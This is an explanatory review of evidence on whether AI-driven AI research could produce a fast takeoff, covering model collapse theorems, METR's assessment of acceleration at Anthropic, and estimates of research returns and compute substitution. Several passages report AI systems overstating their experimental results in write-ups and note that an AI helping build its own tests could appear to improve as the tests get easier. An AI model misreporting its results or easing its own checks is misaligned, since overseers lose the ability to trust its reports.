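training data = α × (outside data) + (1 − α) × (the previous model's output).

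If α stays constant and the model can represent any mixture perfectly, later models approach the real data. If α is 0.1, for example, the original error shrinks by 10% every round. But if α falls to zero, nothing pulls the models back toward the real data, and two kinds of damage build up.

The models lose variety because each one learns from a limited sample. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 outputs and the next model trains on 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A model that only reproduces its sample will then never produce the fact, so later models can't learn it either. Small random errors also accumulate, and the models' average output drifts from the truth.

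Researchers have observed this kind of damage and call it model collapse. But the result about drift assumes that the random error is equally large in every round. If each model trained on twice as many samples as the one before, the total variance would never exceed twice the variance from the first round.

A bigger limitation is that the loop contains no check on whether an output is any good. In AI research, a system can run its new code to see whether it is faster, or train a model and test whether it does better. Zenil counts results like these as outside signal and accepts that the theorems don't cover systems that keep receiving it. He still applied them to the singularity at first, arguing that people who expect one usually imagine AI that needs less and less input from people or its surroundings. But AI that no longer needs people could still get signal from the world, for example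 by running experiments in a laboratory with no human staff. Zenil makes the same point in a later version of the paper, and adds that greater ability may let a system design better experiments.

The theorems also use outside data, in the simplest case human text, as the target, so the best a model can do is match it. If an AI finds a proof no person has thought of, that counts as an error by this measure, because such a proof would hardly ever appear in human text. But it might be exactly the kind of improvement that a takeoff needs.

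Good evidence supports Zenil's more modest conclusion that generating text and retraining on it is not by itself a method of self-improvement. He is also right to worry about who does the checking. An AI that helps to build its own tests can seem to improve because the tests have become easier. Using another AI as the judge may not help much if the two make the same mistakes. When Zenil tested language models on predicting strings of digits, models from the same family departed from a set of reference predictors in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29), although he calls this finding exploratory.

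He says that a system that only imitates data, with no independent checks, would refute his thesis if it kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify. But a fast takeoff doesn't need such a system, because AI companies test their models, so a fast takeoff could happen even if his thesis is true. A proof that a fast takeoff is infeasible would have to allow the AI to run tests, collect new data and change its own design, and still show that the gains are too small, as the nitrogen calculation did with its generous assumptions.

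### Experiments that could narrow the question

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed several practical experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because they think researchers have already got most of what they can from existing data. Estimates of the returns to software research often measure effort by the number of papers published in a field, which misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models rely on "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Data on computing power are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that four companies matched OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training spending for up to eleven years.

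Ho and Whitfill want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. A researcher could test this by training models with all four combinations of algorithms and datasets from 2023 and 2026. Suppose the old algorithms with the old data need 100 units of computing power to reach some level of ability. If new algorithms alone cut this to 80 and new data alone cut it to 15, most of the progress came from data. The implications for an intelligence explosion would depend on how much of the better data AI could have produced without waiting for people or laboratories.

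Assigning computing budgets to researchers at random could show how much a smaller budget reduces what they discover. This is hard to tell at present because the laboratories with the most chips may also attract the best researchers. Companies could run the experiment especially well with AI systems that do research, because they could give identical copies different budgets, or give the same budget to teams of one, ten and a hundred copies. If researchers with small budgets discovered nearly as much, computing power would look like a weaker bottleneck. The experiment would still not show what happens after software has improved a hundredfold, when the ideas that take little computing power to test may have run out.

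Researchers also have to test whether ideas that work in small models work in large ones. The figures below compare two hypothetical training methods with the standard one. Each figure is the computing power the standard method needs divided by what the new method needs, so a figure under 1 means the new method needs more.

| Size of the training run | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of full size | 2.0 | 0.8 |
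| One hundredth | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| One tenth | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Full size | 0.7 | 1.8 |

At full size, Method A is worse than the standard method and Method B is much better, but a laboratory that tested only the smallest models would choose A and reject B. Testing at two or three sizes would reveal the trend, but only a full-size run can show whether it continues. The more often small tests pick the right methods, the less a fixed stock of chips would limit self-improvement. Few organisations can afford a full-size run, which costs as much as training a leading model. Partly for this reason, Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the whole question.

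A reader of their post preferred to study the tasks AI would have to take over, and whether AI is overcoming obstacles such as needing large amounts of data and struggling to learn on the job. That would help show when AI could do the research, but not whether automated research would then speed itself up.

Companies could provide some of the evidence without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest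 efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether measuring efficiency would be more useful than the experiments on computing power that Ho and Whitfill propose.

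## What have measurements shown by late 2026?

There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. People who expect a fast takeoff usually also claim that this feedback loop can sustain itself without a growing supply of people and chips, and that it is fast enough to take AI from human level to far superhuman within about two years. The evidence for these two claims is much weaker, and a measurement that supports one of the three claims may show very little about the others.

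### Progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but didn't try the models.

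The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

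All of these estimates are above 1, so the evidence that some acceleration has occurred is much stronger than the evidence for how large it is. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is uncertain how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

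A single jump can also make a rate of progress look as if it has doubled. If a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 15, the company gains 30 points that year and only 15 the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read this way, with the jump at a model called Mythos, but argues that the scores of the unreleased models don't fit this reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. If so, the acceleration is lasting but smaller than METR's main figure. Another year of scores would help to separate the jump from the change in slope.

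### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

AI progress can accelerate without self-improvement, because a new kind of model can speed it up even if people do all the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward. Reasoning models seemed to be responsible, with a one-off jump in performance followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

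METR therefore also had to estimate how much of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure was a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

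If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it less than doubled Anthropic's pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would have moved at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it also includes the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can at least partly examine the benchmark measurement, but the 80% figure rests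 on the testimony of well-informed people. That testimony deserves some weight because METR controlled its own conclusions and criticised the redactions, even though it thought it might lose access to companies in future by doing so.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

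Even so, speeding up researchers twelvefold could just double the pace of AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out that part of this progress comes from larger training runs, so for software alone to double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thinking. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the existing ones, so Cotra guesses that doubling the overall pace now requires speeding up researchers about 10 times. The agreement with the poll is suggestive, but Cotra's estimate assumes that experiments and thinking matter equally, and a different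 assumption would give a very different number.

The amount of code a company produces is another indirect measure. The amount of code Anthropic merged rose eightfold, and Kwa inferred from this that AI had more than doubled what the company's researchers could do, though others at METR disagreed. When code takes little effort to write, a team can try many ideas it would previously have dropped, and few of them may be any good. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

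Despite these problems, the claim that AI speeds up AI research is well supported. There are also individual cases in which AI systems have directly improved AI development. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. A single improvement can be that small, and it would take about 700 successive improvements of that size to make training a thousand times as fast.

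### Observed or expected?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

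Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the threshold had already been crossed. That isn't certain, because the policy and METR use different baselines. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate in the past, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 1.2 times the average for that period, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to 1.6, which is below the threshold.

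A safety policy can sensibly count expectations, since a company that waits until it has observed a dramatic acceleration has less time to prepare. But the November 10 announcement is a forecast by a company that knows its own plans. Citing it as a measurement of what AI was already doing treats an expectation as an observation, much as one might treat "not ruled out" as "achievable".

### AI working on its own

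In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a more direct test of AI as a researcher. Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

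Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests bear on whether AI can complete a round of self-improvement by itself. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they were bad at finding important ideas and judging whether their results were good. If people still have to do those parts, self-improvement can't go faster than people can do them. Overstated results are a particular problem, because a system that treats a failed experiment as a success will base its next improvement on a false result.

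Both studies are small. Epoch AI's test covered one training method, and the other study used two questions. They show that some capable models failed at some hard problems, but not how long such failures will continue. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so a result from July or October may soon be out of date.

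The interviews at Anthropic gave similar results. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

AI could have sped up research a good deal while remaining a poor independent researcher. A very fast assistant can save a good scientist most of the working week yet produce nothing worth publishing on its own. METR's findings are mostly about AI as an assistant, while the mathematical models of an intelligence explosion usually start with AI that can replace the scientist.

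### Are the returns high enough?

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends partly on r, the returns to software research. In the basic growth model, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson found that software in several areas of AI and computer science had probably improved faster than the number of researchers working on it had grown. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. If the first doubling takes six months and nothing else holds up the research, ten doublings would take five years at the bottom of that range and 15 months at the top. The range therefore includes both a fast takeoff and steady growth too slow to be one.

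Tadepalli's October 2026 paper estimates separate returns for efficiency (how much research a chip produces) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). In the model, both returns have to exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

The central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, both measured in doublings a year. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings.

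The figure for efficiency growth combines four estimates that differ widely. The table shows the returns we would get using each estimate alone, with the same figure for staff.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
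| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The first row is closest to the input Tadepalli's model uses, because it measures how cheaply a laboratory can run its AI researchers. But it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. The last row is low because its researchers attributed most of the historical gains to changes that help more as training runs get larger. If they are right, much of the progress in the other rows might not continue at a company that can't get more chips.

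Capability returns look better, and Tadepalli estimated them at 3.45, well above the threshold. He derived this from the growth in AI models' time horizon, METR's measure of how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's collection, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

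The paper's central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, but the simulation behind its 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 has a median of only 2.01. The median is lower mainly because the central estimate uses values for two inputs, the pattern of task lengths and the ease of replacing one task with another, from the upper part of the simulation's ranges. The central estimate is therefore somewhat optimistic even compared with the paper's own simulation.

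Both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with a loop that accelerates and with one that dies away. In the basic model, if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, ten doublings would take 17 months at an r of 2.52, about four years at 1.07 and about 1,800 years at 0.45.

An interval that includes 1 doesn't show that r is close to 1, or that the chance of an explosion is 50%. In Tadepalli's simulation, the returns to efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of cases, the returns to capability in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% is the share of cases in which a simplified model explodes, with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, and different ranges would give a different share.

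Other estimates of returns to software research are inconclusive. Tadepalli lists figures from Davidson and Houlden, from Ho and Whitfill, and from a 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
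| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that a software intelligence explosion is feasible. The whole range for language models is above 1, though only just. But Ho and Whitfill themselves think the existing data are poor. The agreement between estimates is also less impressive because they all cover periods when computing power was growing, and the returns on a fixed stock of chips may be lower.

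Tadepalli's figures also cover different periods, since the data on the cost of running AI span April 2024 to November 2025 while the data on staff mostly begin in late 2022. His model represents AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency. An AI that chose much better experiments than people do could speed up research in a way that the model would not capture.

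### Can more thinking make up for fewer chips?

Even with high returns, the loop could stall if AI researchers run out of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace computing power with labour. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on the fact that computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should respond by using far more computing power per researcher, but if each is of little use without the other, it should keep them in roughly the same proportion. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of that response.

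In their simpler version, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much computing power per researcher if researchers became twice as expensive relative to chips. Computing power and researchers would be good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion as long as r was above 1.

In their other version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though the price of computing power fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

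So the same 27 observations suggest that a shortage of chips would hardly matter if experiments can be any size, but would stop the loop if they have to be near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and each has a serious problem. If the simpler version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero. The other version assumes that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure the effect of that number.

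METR's findings are weak evidence that AI labour can partly replace experiments. If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and training compute did not grow faster than before, then extra AI labour was useful without a matching increase in the size of training runs. That would be surprising if the elasticity were zero and experiments were already the bottleneck. However, Anthropic may have moved more of its chips to experiments, and METR did not verify how the company divided its computing power. A twofold speed-up also doesn't show that labour could keep replacing experiments up to a hundredfold speed-up.

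Whether the loop can sustain itself is therefore still an open question. The estimates of returns make the claim credible but are too imprecise to establish it, and the evidence on computing power is mixed. METR's assessment doesn't test the claim directly, because Anthropic was still hiring and the assessment did not hold Anthropic's supply of chips fixed.

### Is the loop fast?

The title of Cotra's post refers to AI research that is already accelerating. According to its subtitle, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The data show that the pace at Anthropic has risen once, but the forecast depends mostly on whether it will keep rising, which the data don't show.

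Suppose progress is now running at twice its old pace. The table shows how much progress the next two years would bring, measured in years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next two years |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old pace at once | 2 years' worth |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 4 years' worth |
| It doubles again every year | 9 years' worth |
| It doubles again every six months | 22 years' worth |

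METR's benchmark data are a poor guide to which row is right, because the trend line bends only once, and one bend isn't enough to measure a rate of compounding. The pace could fall. Cotra points out that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. If the help stopped growing, the acceleration would fade. But the models providing that help are also improving, and they may soon take over work that people still do.

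Nobody knows how much progress separates human-level AI from far superhuman AI, either. If the gap is four years of progress at the old pace, sustaining twice that pace would close it in two years, which would be a fast takeoff. If the gap is twenty years of progress, only the pace in the last row would be enough. A benchmark index can't measure this gap because no score on it marks where AI becomes far superhuman.

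*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is stronger evidence than the usual claim that nothing rules a takeoff out, because METR looked for bottlenecks inside a company where they would probably show up. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the search was. The finding also covers only one year, and a bottleneck could appear after that.

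Forecasters who expect a slowdown have to extrapolate too. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI shows diminishing returns, and critics objected to how he fitted curves to the data. Early data are a poor guide to where a curve will level off. For example, one quantity might grow exponentially from 1, while another also starts at 1 and grows almost identically at first, but will level off at 100. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 9.2, and ordinary noise in benchmark scores could hide the difference. When the first reaches 100, the second is at only 50.

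Diminishing returns stop the loop only if they are steep enough to bring r below 1, so evidence that AI improvements are getting harder to find doesn't by itself show that the loop will stop.

The claim that the loop is fast has the least support of the three. No published measurement covers several rounds of self-improvement with people and chips held fixed, so there is no record of how long such rounds take or whether they get shorter. The speed measured so far is that of a company whose human researchers have very good tools, and it might rise or fall once AI does the research without humans.
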